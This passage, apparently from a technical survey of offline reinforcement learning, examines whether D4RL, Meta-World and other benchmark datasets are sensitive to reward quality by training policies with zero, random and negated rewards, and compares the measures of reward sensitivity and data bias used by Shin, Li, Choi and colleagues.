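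On Hopper's random dataset, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward, 22.6 with zero reward and 30.5 with the negated reward. With the true reward and the falls removed, it scored 18.8, so the missing falls explain most of the apparent gain from using a wrong reward.

The effect weakens on the more varied medium-replay data. With the negated reward, PSPI's hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test episode but scored only 31.0. Hopper's true reward is 1 for each step upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The data probably contain ways of staying upright without moving forward, and the negated reward favours those. Even so, ATAC scored far above behaviour cloning with every wrong reward on this dataset. Pessimism can therefore contribute substantially even when a wrong reward gives a much lower score than the true reward.

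HalfCheetah has no length bias, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The medium-expert recordings range in score from 0 to nearly 100, and in all of them the body runs to the end of the episode. With the negated reward, four of the five algorithms scored between 37.9 and 42.4, close to the 40.7 average of the medium dataset, which makes up half of the medium-expert data. The reward apparently determined which half the policy resembled. Choi and colleagues later used the same three wrong rewards to check whether a dataset was suitable for preference learning.

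The exceptions on HalfCheetah were CQL, which did slightly better with zero reward than with the true one, and Decision Transformer, whose performance hardly changed with the reward. A dataset can therefore appear sensitive to the reward with one algorithm and insensitive with another. On the HalfCheetah expert data, where imitation is enough, ATAC scored 94.0 with the true reward and between 92.4 and 93.1 with the wrong ones.

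CQL and IQL often failed on Hopper and Walker2d under wrong rewards, but this is weak evidence that they need a good reward there. On Walker2d's medium dataset, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without terminal signals.

Zero reward labels may also do more damage in algorithms that build value estimates on other value estimates, because the errors can compound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) offers this explanation for why zero labels affected IQL and CQL more than BPPO, a policy-optimisation algorithm. It trained all three for a task in which a car must brake for pedestrians hidden from view. It compared them by mean reward during training, which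 is less direct evidence than the simulator scores of Li and colleagues.

### Manipulation tasks

Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories for each of 15 Meta-World tasks. A scripted controller produced ten, and the same controller with random noise added to its actions produced the other 100. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the actions range from −1 to 1. The researchers then tested each policy on 50 goal positions that did not appear in the recordings.

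A good policy finishes these tasks quickly, so long recordings are usually failures. Li and colleagues reversed this by ending an episode when the arm reached its goal and marking the last state as terminal. An algorithm then treats success as a state that lasts forever, while a failed recording stops after 500 steps, with no data beyond that point. The original environment has no terminal signal and every episode lasts 500 steps, so its data would generally have no positive bias. The results therefore depend on this design choice.

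They also rescaled the true reward to lie between −1 and 0, which makes the negated reward positive or zero. Failed recordings are longer and generally have a much higher return under the negated reward, so only pessimism about what follows the time limit can count against them. The discount factor determines how much that pessimism counts. A penalty 500 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its size with the $\gamma = 0.998$ that Li and colleagues used on Meta-World, but would count for less than 1 per cent with $\gamma = 0.99$.

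The table gives success rates for behaviour cloning and ATAC on five of the tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg from the side | 58 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| Reach a position | 59 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
| Push an object | 19 | 48 | 48 | 27 |
| Insert by hand | 39 | 80 | 36 | 61 |
| Open a drawer | 88 | 72 | 35 | 69 |

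ATAC inserted the peg more often with the negated reward than with the true one, and much more often than behaviour cloning did. In hand insertion, however, replacing the true reward with zeros cut ATAC's success rate by more than half. In drawer opening, ATAC did worse than behaviour cloning even with the true reward. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting or optimisation errors in such cases. When an algorithm learns poorly from the true reward, a small difference in performance between true and wrong rewards is little evidence of data bias.

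The other algorithms were less consistent. IQL inserted the peg in 60 per cent of trials with the true reward and 61 per cent with zero reward, but in only 11 per cent with the negated reward. CQL opened a door in 82 per cent of trials with the true reward, 7 per cent with zero reward and none with the negated reward, but it closed a drawer in at least 91 per cent of trials with each of the three rewards.

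### Choosing the data instead of the reward

Li and colleagues think this robustness could be useful. If good rewards are hard to obtain, developers could collect or filter the recordings so that an algorithm that stays within them behaves as intended. In medicine, for example, an algorithm might learn to avoid harming patients without recordings of patients coming to harm. The project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, contrasts this with constrained offline RL, which learns to satisfy safety limits from both safe and unsafe recordings.

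Li and colleagues tried the idea on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which unsafe behaviour incurs a cost. They removed every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, using the ordinary task reward. ATAC's average cost was at or below the limit on nine of the 16 datasets. On the four circle tasks, it was between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit. The theorem guarantees safety only if some safe policy can stay within the filtered data, and removing the unsafe transitions does not ensure that such a policy exists. Specialised algorithms also had trouble with the circle datasets, so Li and colleagues suggest that it is hard to learn a safe policy from them.

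The same mechanism makes the choice of recordings matter more. Li and colleagues argue that without a good reward, a more diverse dataset can make the policy worse, because it gives the policy more ways to stay within the data. They also warn that the bias in the data may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. For example, if the recordings reflect racial or gender bias, a pessimistic algorithm may reproduce it, and relabelling the recordings with a different reward may not correct it.

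## Testing a dataset with wrong rewards

The wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used to study pessimism can also test a benchmark. A researcher trains the same algorithm on a dataset twice, once with the true reward and once with a wrong one, and compares the two policies' returns under the true reward. If the returns are similar, a good policy score on that dataset is not evidence of a good reward model. Li and colleagues recommend that papers on offline RL algorithms include the same comparison, because an algorithm may score well by staying within the data rather than by maximising the reward.

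The test requires the true reward and a simulator in which to run the policies, so researchers can use it to check a benchmark in advance, but not on a real task whose reward is unknown. It is also slow. One training run took Li and colleagues about 5.5 hours on a cloud machine for most of their algorithms. Comparing the true reward with three wrong ones over ten random seeds takes 40 runs, or about 220 hours of computing for a single dataset and algorithm. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to find a measure of data bias that doesn't require training policies.

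### A precedent from imitation learning

Shin and colleagues cite an earlier warning from imitation learning, in *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020). *DERAIL* is a set of very small tasks that each check for one flaw in algorithms that learn from people. Two of the tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, have three states. The agent can alternate between two of the states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to prolong the episode as long as possible in EarlyTerm+ and end it immediately in EarlyTerm−.

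Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, an imitation method that rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell apart from an expert's. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Each implementation had a built-in tendency to prolong or shorten episodes, whatever the expert did. It would have looked like a good imitator if it had been tested only on a task that suited this tendency.

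These tasks test algorithms that can interact with the environment. Shin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to fixed datasets and looked for ones on which an algorithm needs an informative reward to do well.

### The audit of D4RL

Shin and colleagues trained AWR on 17 D4RL datasets and averaged the results over three seeds. Their wrong rewards were zero everywhere and a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They also listed the score of a random policy, which needs no training. Let $b$ be the best and $w$ the worst of these three scores, and let $J_{\text{true}}$ be the score with the true reward. Their measure of reward sensitivity is

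$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - b,\; 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - w} \times 100\%$$

The denominator is the distance from the worst score to the true-reward score, and the numerator is the part of that distance that AWR covered only with the true reward. On the smaller maze, Maze2D umaze, the true reward produced a return of 104.4. The best score without it was 56.5, from the constant reward, and the worst was 49.5, from the random policy. The degradation is therefore

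$$\frac{104.4 - 56.5}{104.4 - 49.5} = \frac{47.9}{54.9} \approx 87\%$$

On Hopper's medium dataset, the true reward produced 1,152.1 and the constant reward 1,192.8. The numerator would be negative, so the formula sets it to zero and the degradation is 0%.

Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20 per cent to choose datasets for their later experiments, so that a learned reward would have room to improve on an uninformative one. The table shows the five datasets they chose, followed by six of the other twelve.

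| Dataset | True reward | Zero | Constant | Random policy | Degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3 |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3 |
| Flow merge, random | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7 |
| Kitchen complete | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0 |
| Kitchen mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
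| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 669.9 | 560.5 | 401.7 | −285.8 | 11.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | −285.8 | 4.6 |
| Flow ring, random | −42.5 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −166.2 | 0.3 |
| Hopper random | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0 |

Policies trained with the constant reward scored higher than those trained with the true reward on six of the 17 datasets, including four of the five Hopper datasets. Shin and colleagues conclude that reward learning matters most when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks. The mazes fit this description well, since their recordings show a ball travelling to random places, and imitating them does not bring the ball to the goal.

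The choice of wrong reward affects which datasets pass. If Shin and colleagues had used only the zero reward, the degradation would have been 90 per cent instead of 0 on Hopper's random dataset and 26 per cent on its expert dataset, and both would have passed. On both datasets, training with the constant reward does at least as well as training with the true one, probably because of the leak through episode endings. A learned reward could benefit from the same leak.

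When the random policy is the best of the three, the formula has the weakness of making a dataset look less sensitive if the uninformative rewards lead to worse policies. On the Flow merge dataset, the random policy scored 117.0, and the policies trained with the two uninformative rewards scored about 85. If those two had scored 0, the denominator would have grown from 75.1 to 160.3, and the degradation would have fallen from 58 to 27 per cent.

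The published returns for HalfCheetah's random dataset give a degradation of 19.98 per cent, so rounding determines whether it exceeds the threshold. The experiment used only three seeds and the table gives no standard errors, so a repeat could easily put the dataset on the other side of the threshold.

### A different formula in the appendix

The appendix contains the same audit for BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but there Shin and colleagues divide by the size of the true-reward score:

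$$\frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - b,\; 0)}{|J_{\text{true}}|} \times 100\%$$

For AWR on the smaller maze, this gives 47.9/104.4, or about 46 per cent instead of 87 per cent. The formula dates from the 2021 workshop paper, in which Shin and colleagues used it for AWR with a threshold of 25 per cent.

The older formula depends on where the return scale has its zero, which is arbitrary in most of these tasks. HalfCheetah's random dataset has a degradation of 539.1 per cent in the workshop paper and 20.0 per cent in the later one, although the returns are identical. The older figure is so large because the true-reward score, 11.0, is close to zero. Adding a constant to every return does not change the newer formula's result, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Under the new formula, the old threshold would have excluded this dataset, but a threshold of 20 per cent keeps the same five datasets.

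In the kitchen rows, a random policy scores zero, so both formulas should give the same percentages, and the two papers do report the same ones. But those percentages do not follow from the published scores. For the complete dataset, the true reward and the zero reward both scored 0.3, which implies a degradation of 0, but the table gives 25.0. Rounding could explain the difference, since scores of 0.33 and 0.25 would give about 25 per cent.

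At least one number in the table's row for the mixed dataset must be wrong. The constant reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so the degradation must be 0 whatever the unrounded scores were, but the table lists it as 16.7.

The error in the mixed row doesn't affect the later experiments, because the mixed dataset fails the test either way. The complete dataset passed, and Shin and colleagues write that performance there drops significantly without the true reward. This is surprising, because the dataset consists of demonstrations of the whole task, so imitation should be enough. The results for the other three algorithms don't support the claim, with degradation on the same dataset of 0 per cent for BCQ, 12.0 for BEAR and 14.3 for CQL.

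### Sensitivity depends on the algorithm as well as the data

The next table compares the four algorithms on eight datasets. Each cell shows the percentage degradation by the appendix formula before the slash and by the main formula after it. The main-formula figures are recalculated from the published returns where necessary.

| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D umaze | 45.9 / 87.3 | 52.5 / 80.8 | 10.3 / 31.7 | 40.7 / 75.0 |
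| Maze2D medium | 66.7 / 86.3 | 58.0 / 74.2 | 0 / 0 | 58.5 / 71.5 |
| Flow merge, random | 27.0 / 57.7 | 61.0 / 93.9 | 0 / 0 | 25.0 / 37.0 |
| Flow ring, random | 0.9 / 0.3 | 392.3 / 31.1 | 0 / 0 | 274.1 / 20.4 |
| HalfCheetah random | 539.1 / 20.0 | 133.9 / 0.3 | 160.5 / 0.5 | 105.0 / 96.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 4.9 / 4.6 | 6.3 / 5.8 | 14.3 / 13.5 | 79.6 / 72.9 |
| Hopper random | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 2.9 / 3.1 | 47.2 / 47.7 |
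| Hopper medium | 0 / 0 | 8.7 / 8.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, wrong rewards reduce performance by about 5 per cent with AWR, 6 per cent with BCQ and 14 per cent with BEAR, but by 80 per cent with CQL. A researcher who tested the dataset with AWR would reject it, even though it is very sensitive to the reward with CQL. Reward sensitivity therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, and datasets that suit AWR may not suit IQL, the usual choice in work on offline preferences.

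The formula also matters more for some algorithms than for others. On HalfCheetah's random dataset, BCQ earned −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the constant, a trivial difference compared with the random policy's −285.8. This difference is 133.9 per cent by the appendix formula but 0.3 per cent by the main formula, under which only CQL clearly benefits from the reward.

A degradation of zero can mean that the algorithm failed to learn. On the medium maze, BEAR loses nothing when the true reward is missing, but it earned only 18.6 with the true reward, less than half the random policy's 44.8. Its result therefore isn't evidence about whether the maze requires a good reward, though the other three algorithms show that it does. AWR has a similar problem on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. With the true reward, it earned 669.9 there, compared with 4,096.0 on the medium dataset, which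 makes up half of the medium-expert data. The 11.4 per cent degradation on medium-expert is therefore weak evidence that the reward doesn't matter there.

Even the same algorithm can give different results in different studies. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, with performance measured as the gain over the random policy's score, the best uninformative reward lowered CQL's performance by 76 per cent in the experiments of Shin and colleagues, but by only 29 per cent in those of Li and colleagues, where the score fell from 48.2 to 34.2.

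Tuning may account for part of this gap. Shin and colleagues report a single group of settings for CQL, suggested by CQL's author. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each reward. Strong pessimism limits the damage from a useless reward, and on this dataset they chose the weakest of four settings for the true reward and the strongest for every wrong one.

Tuning the algorithm's settings separately for each reward shows how well an uninformative reward could do, which makes it hard for a dataset to pass by accident. Fixed settings are closer to practice when someone compares several reward models with one configuration of the algorithm. However, if a researcher tunes the settings only for the true reward, the drop in performance under other rewards partly reflects the tuning.

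Changes to the data need the same care. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls only from the data for runs with wrong rewards. For CQL on Hopper's medium-replay dataset, removing the falls lowers the score about as much as a wrong reward appears to.

Comparing a zero reward with a constant reward is also a simple way to spot noise. In HalfCheetah, every episode has the same length, so the two rewards contain equally little information. With CQL on the expert dataset, Shin and colleagues obtained a return of 45.5 from the constant reward and 3,546.6 from the zero reward. This gap must come from chance or from how the training handles numbers of different sizes, and it gives an idea of how far to trust the other comparisons on that dataset.

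### Measuring the bias in the data

Li and colleagues propose a different measure, an estimate of the positive data bias. Let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{random}}$ and $J_{\text{negated}}$ be the true returns of policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards, and let $\hat J^*$ be an estimate of the best possible return. The estimated bias is

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\right)}$$

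If the worst of the three policies is as good as the estimated optimum, the denominator is zero and the bias is infinite. If the worst policy scores zero, the bias is 1.

The word "random" means different things in the two measures. Here, it refers to a policy trained on random reward labels. In the tables of Shin and colleagues, it evidently refers to a policy that acts at random, because the score is the same for every dataset and algorithm within a task. For example, the score is −285.8 for all HalfCheetah datasets, from random to expert, whereas the score of a trained policy would vary with the dataset. Neither meaning refers to D4RL's random datasets.

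The larger difference is in purpose. Shin and colleagues take the best result without reward information to test whether a policy could have reached its score without a good reward model. Li and colleagues take the worst result with a wrong reward to measure how far the data protect the policy from a bad reward. Their measure also leaves out the score with the true reward.

The table below applies both measures to Li and colleagues' ATAC scores. The degradation uses the zero and random rewards and a random policy, whose normalised score is about 0. The bias uses $\hat J^* = 100$, the normalised score of an expert. This value is consistent with the infinite bias that Li and colleagues report for the Hopper and Walker2d expert datasets, where ATAC never scored below 107. For Hopper, the true-reward scores come from the runs without recorded falls.

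| Dataset | True reward | Best uninformative reward | Worst wrong reward | Degradation (%) | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 99.4 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 22 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah random | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 16 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 49 | 1.7 |
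| HalfCheetah expert | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 2 | 13.2 |

A high estimated bias rules out a dataset for comparing reward models, because the policy trained with even the worst reward has little room for improvement. A low bias doesn't guarantee that a dataset is suitable. HalfCheetah's random dataset has almost the lowest possible bias, but ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, including the true one. The medium and medium-expert datasets have the same estimated bias of 1.7, although the true reward matters three times as much on medium-expert.

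The two measures can also disagree when only the negated reward lowers the score much. On Walker2d's medium-expert dataset without falls, PSPI scored 111.7 with the true reward, 109.2 with random rewards and 75.5 with the negated reward. The estimated bias is about 4, which suggests that the reward has some influence. But the degradation is only about 2 per cent, so a reward model with no information about the task could still have produced an excellent score.

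### What each wrong reward can detect

Training with a zero reward shows how well the algorithm and the recordings do together without any help from the reward. This test can miss shortcuts through episode length that a learned reward would benefit from, as it does on Hopper's random dataset.

A constant reward can reveal such shortcuts only if it has the right sign, so a researcher who doesn't know whether longer or shorter episodes are better should try both signs. Shin and colleagues used the dataset's average reward, which tests only one sign. When episodes have a fixed length, a constant reward adds little to what the zero reward shows, except as a check for noise.

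Random rewards add variation that the algorithm may try to fit, but they are a poor imitation of a bad reward model. A neural network usually gives similar rewards to similar states, so its errors push the policy consistently in some direction, while independent random rewards tend to cancel out over many transitions. A reward model with systematic errors may therefore harm the policy even on a dataset where random rewards do not.

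The negated reward is the most extreme systematic error. If a policy trained with it still does well, most of the performance must come from the recordings and the algorithm's pessimism. But poor performance does not prove that the dataset is useful for evaluating reward models. The negated reward contains all the information in the true reward with the sign reversed, and a user without a good reward model is more likely to have an uninformative reward than a perfectly inverted one. The zero, constant and random rewards are therefore the better comparison for choosing a benchmark.

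These rewards establish the gap in policy score between having no reward information and having the true reward. They don't show whether the score would distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one, because a reward that only roughly captures the goal might be enough to close most of that gap.

Behaviour cloning belongs in the comparison because it uses no reward and no pessimism. If an algorithm with a wrong reward scores about the same as behaviour cloning, imitation is enough to explain its score. If it scores much higher, as ATAC does on Hopper's medium dataset, the algorithm must be doing more than imitating the data. The audit by Shin and colleagues in effect includes this baseline for AWR, because AWR with zero reward is behaviour cloning. Their tables have no such baseline for BCQ, BEAR and CQL.

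Behaviour cloning can also be the strongest baseline without reward information. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 46.4 with zero reward, while behaviour cloning scored 67.9. Including cloning among the baselines cuts the degradation from 49 to 26 per cent. A reward model that brought ATAC to 60 would beat every wrong reward on this dataset but still do worse than behaviour cloning, which needs no reward.

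Finally, behaviour cloning helps to identify algorithms that cannot use the reward. In the Meta-World task of closing a box, Li and colleagues found that ATAC succeeded in 20 per cent of trials with the true reward, 50 per cent with zero reward and 53 per cent with the negated reward. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions without using the reward, succeeded in 57 per cent, far more than ATAC with the true reward. The ATAC results therefore do not establish that the recordings make the reward unnecessary, because a better algorithm might need an accurate reward for this task.

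## Building datasets of mixed quality

A dataset can fail a wrong-reward test because nearly all its recordings are good, so imitating them is enough to produce a good policy, or because nearly all are bad, so even the true reward cannot produce one. A dataset for comparing reward models therefore needs both good and bad behaviour, in proportions that depend on the algorithm and the task.

### How much good behaviour a dataset needs

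An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a dataset contains a single state with two recorded actions. The good action earns a reward of 1, the bad one earns 0, and a share $p$ of the recordings take the good one. The average reward is $p$, so the advantages are $1-p$ for the good action and $-p$ for the bad one. AWR with $\beta = 0.5$ gives each good action $\exp(1/0.5) \approx 7.39$ times the weight of a bad one. Its policy picks the good action with probability

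$$\frac{7.39p}{7.39p + 1 - p}$$

With zero reward, AWR copies the recordings, so it picks the good action with probability $p$. The gap between the two probabilities is the reward sensitivity of this small dataset. The table also shows a longer task, in which the policy must choose correctly in ten such states in a row to succeed.

| Share of good actions | One choice, zero reward | One choice, true reward | Gap | Ten choices, zero reward | Ten choices, true reward | Gap |
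|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For a single choice, the gap is largest, at 0.46, when about 27 per cent of the recorded actions are good. At 95 per cent, imitation already picks the good action almost every time, so the reward can add very little. At 5 per cent, the true reward makes the good action more than five times as likely, but the policy still usually picks the bad one.

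The best share also depends on how strongly the algorithm responds to the reward. For AWR, the gap is largest at $p = 1/(1+e^{1/(2\beta)})$, which is 12 per cent for $\beta = 0.25$ and 38 per cent for $\beta = 1$. An algorithm that weights the reward more heavily can use good actions that are rarer in the data.

When a task requires ten choices in a row, the best share of good actions in the dataset rises to about 80 per cent. Small error rates add up over a long task, so imitation fails 40 per cent of the time even when 95 per cent of the recorded actions are good. When only 27 per cent are good, even the true reward rarely leads to success. Data that suit a short task can therefore be far too poor for a long one.

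The example leaves out pessimism, errors in the value estimates and generalisation between states, so its percentages are not targets for a real dataset.

### Recordings from half-trained agents

Choi and colleagues built new datasets because policies trained on D4RL can score well even with wrong rewards. They made some from the experience of agents in training and others from a mixture of scripted behaviour.

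For the medium-replay datasets, they trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns by practising in the environment, on the true reward. They ran it with three random seeds per task, kept the experience stored during training, and stopped when the average success rate was near 50 per cent. Because they measured success only every 50,000 steps, the final rate ranged from 32 per cent on one task to 78 per cent on another. They made eight such datasets for Meta-World and three for the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking and hopping. The Control Suite tasks have no success rate, so they stopped collecting data there when the return was about half its level at convergence.

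The share of recorded episodes that succeed is lower than the agent's final success rate, because the recordings go back to the start of training, when the agent had learned nothing. If the success rate rose steadily from 0 to 50 per cent, only about a quarter of the episodes would be successes.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) later used the same Meta-World datasets and listed their sizes, which range from 100,000 for tasks such as opening a drawer to 800,000 for closing a box, presumably counted in transitions. The sizes probably differ because agents took longer to reach the stopping point on some tasks, which left larger datasets with more failed attempts.

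### A mixture of scripted behaviour

The medium-expert recipe requires no training, because Meta-World provides an expert controller for each task. Choi and colleagues followed earlier work, including *Inverse Preference Learning* by Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, and combined 600 trajectories per task:

- 50 from the expert for the task
- 50 from the same expert with the object and goal in other random positions
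- 100 from the expert for a different Meta-World task
- 200 from a policy that acts at random
- 200 from a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random action otherwise

They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every policy's actions. Meta-World actions range from −1 to 1, so about a third of the time, the noise in each action component is larger in magnitude than any value the policy could choose. Even the 50 expert trajectories are therefore rough demonstrations.

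The recordings in the mixture differ in purpose as well as in skill. Those with other goals or from other tasks contain competent movements that lead to the wrong result. A policy that imitates them may move well and still fail, and the reward separates them from recordings of the right task. The half-random policy adds mistakes partway through the task, so the data also include bad actions in states that the expert visits.

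Random recordings mainly widen coverage. They include the results of poor actions, and they let a policy stay within the data without doing anything useful. Pessimism alone then gives little guidance, because a policy that moves the arm at random is as well supported by the data as one that completes the task.

### Results with wrong rewards

Choi and colleagues then trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with zero, random and negated rewards. The table shows IQL's success rates (%) on the medium-replay datasets, averaged over six seeds, alongside that of the SAC agents when collection ended.

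| Task | SAC at the end of collection | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 47.0 | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 36.0 | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Close a box | 46.0 | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Turn a dial | 49.3 | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Sweep an object off the table | 32.0 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 55.3 | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
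| Open a drawer | 61.3 | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Pull a lever | 78.0 | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

On every task, IQL lost at least 69 per cent of its success rate when the true reward was replaced with the better of two uninformative ones, zero and random. Shin and colleagues had accepted D4RL datasets with a degradation of only 20 per cent. Results with zero and random rewards differed by at most 3.4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap to the true reward.

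The medium-expert datasets passed just as clearly. IQL closed the box in 65.0 per cent of trials with the true reward and 3.7 per cent with zero reward. The rates were 85.3 and 5.0 per cent for sweeping, and 65.0 and 2.3 per cent for hammering a nail. With the true reward, IQL closed the box less often here than with the replay data, where it succeeded in 93.4 per cent of trials. Poor recordings can lower the best attainable score as well as the score without a reward.

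On the DeepMind Control Suite, the walker's return was 839.6 with the true reward, 189.6 with zero reward and 234.1 with random rewards. The hopper's returns were 158.0, 18.9 and 19.8. Locomotion data can therefore be sensitive to the reward. The contrast with D4RL's Hopper and Walker2d is probably partly because episodes in this suite normally run for a fixed time even if the body falls, so good behaviour doesn't produce longer recordings than bad behaviour.

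The datasets still differ in how much room they leave for comparing reward models. In drawer opening and sweeping an object into a hole, IQL succeeded about a quarter of the time without any reward information. Since IQL with zero reward is close to behaviour cloning, imitation probably accounts for most of these successes. A reward model that yields 25 per cent success on either task has added nothing measurable. Drawer opening also leaves little room for improvement, because an ordinary reward model trained on 500 labels already yielded 98.1 per cent success. The drawer-opening dataset clearly separates useful rewards from useless ones, but it is much less suited to ranking the useful ones.

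Choi and colleagues ran this check only with IQL, using fixed settings that a software library provides for locomotion tasks. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each reward, which gives wrong rewards a better chance of doing well. The first study's results therefore show that the datasets are sensitive to the reward under one common configuration of IQL, but a more pessimistic algorithm might still do well on them with a wrong reward.

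### Why the same tasks gave different results elsewhere

Li and colleagues found that policies trained with wrong rewards often succeeded on Meta-World. ATAC opened a drawer in 69 per cent of trials with the negated reward, while IQL never did so on the data of Choi and colleagues. Both papers used Meta-World, but with different recordings, episode endings and algorithms.

Li and colleagues used only recordings of an expert attempting the right task. Their data also included a terminal signal at success, so a policy could safely stay within the data by finishing the task. Choi and colleagues' recipes add other kinds of behaviour and include no such signal. If every episode has the same length, a failed recording stays within the data for as many steps as a successful one.

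The choice of algorithm probably contributed too, since IQL performed worse than ATAC with the negated reward on some of Li and colleagues' data. Separating the two influences would require running ATAC on the newer datasets and tuning it for each reward, as Li and colleagues did. Their theory suggests that policies trained with wrong rewards would still do badly there, because a policy can fail in many ways while staying within the data, but neither paper tested this.

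The name of a recipe is also not enough to tell whether reward quality will change the policy. D4RL's medium-replay dataset for HalfCheetah, for example, failed the audit by Shin and colleagues. Part of the difference between tasks may come from how they are scored. A HalfCheetah policy that imitates mediocre running earns a mediocre return, whereas a robot arm that makes one serious mistake while closing a box usually gets no credit, as in the example with ten choices. Success rates can therefore make the effect of a reward look larger than returns do.

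### Measuring how mixed a dataset is

Measuring the mixture without training policies would save much of the computation these checks require. An obvious candidate measure is the success rate of the agent that collected the data, which is somewhat informative for the replay datasets. Excluding the lever task, ranking these datasets by IQL's success rate with zero reward gives almost the same order as ranking them by their agents' final success rates.

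The lever task does not fit this pattern. Its agents had the highest final success rate, 78 per cent, yet IQL with zero reward pulled the lever in only 1.3 per cent of trials. The agents may have learned the task suddenly between two measurements, which would leave few successes among the recordings. The share of successful episodes in the data would be a better guide than the final success rate, but it does not show what the failures look like or whether the algorithm can distinguish them from the successes.

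Kang and Oh use a theoretical measure of coverage, the trajectory concentrability coefficient. Let $d^{\pi^*}(\tau)$ be the probability that the best policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, and $d^{\mu}(\tau)$ the probability that the policy behind the recordings does. The coefficient is an upper bound on their ratio over all trajectories:

$$\sup_\tau \frac{d^{\pi^*}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)} \le C_{\mathrm{TR}}$$

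If a share $q$ of the recordings comes from the best policy, $C_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is at most $1/q$. This bound is 2 when half of the recordings come from that policy and 12 when one in twelve does.

In Kang and Oh's guarantee for their algorithm, the number of preference labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the square of this coefficient, so raising the coefficient from 2 to 12 would multiply that number by 36. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real tasks may need far fewer labels. Still, it suggests that diluting good recordings with bad ones, which makes the reward matter more, may also make it harder to learn.

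The coefficient measures coverage of whole trajectories. Kang and Oh note that when rewards are known, offline RL can succeed if the data cover the individual steps of the best policy, even if no single trajectory contains them all. For learning from preferences, they cite a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues showing that the data must cover whole trajectories. If a replay dataset's good steps are scattered over many failed episodes, training on the true reward may therefore produce a good policy, but the theory doesn't guarantee one from a learned reward.

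The coefficient is hard to use in practice because computing it requires the best policy and the probabilities of entire trajectories, which are rarely available for a robot task. It also measures only whether good behaviour is present, so a dataset of pure expert demonstrations has the ideal value of 1 even though it is useless for comparing reward models. A benchmark designer would also need to measure how much bad behaviour the data contain. For now, training with wrong rewards is the more direct test.

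### Which datasets recent papers use

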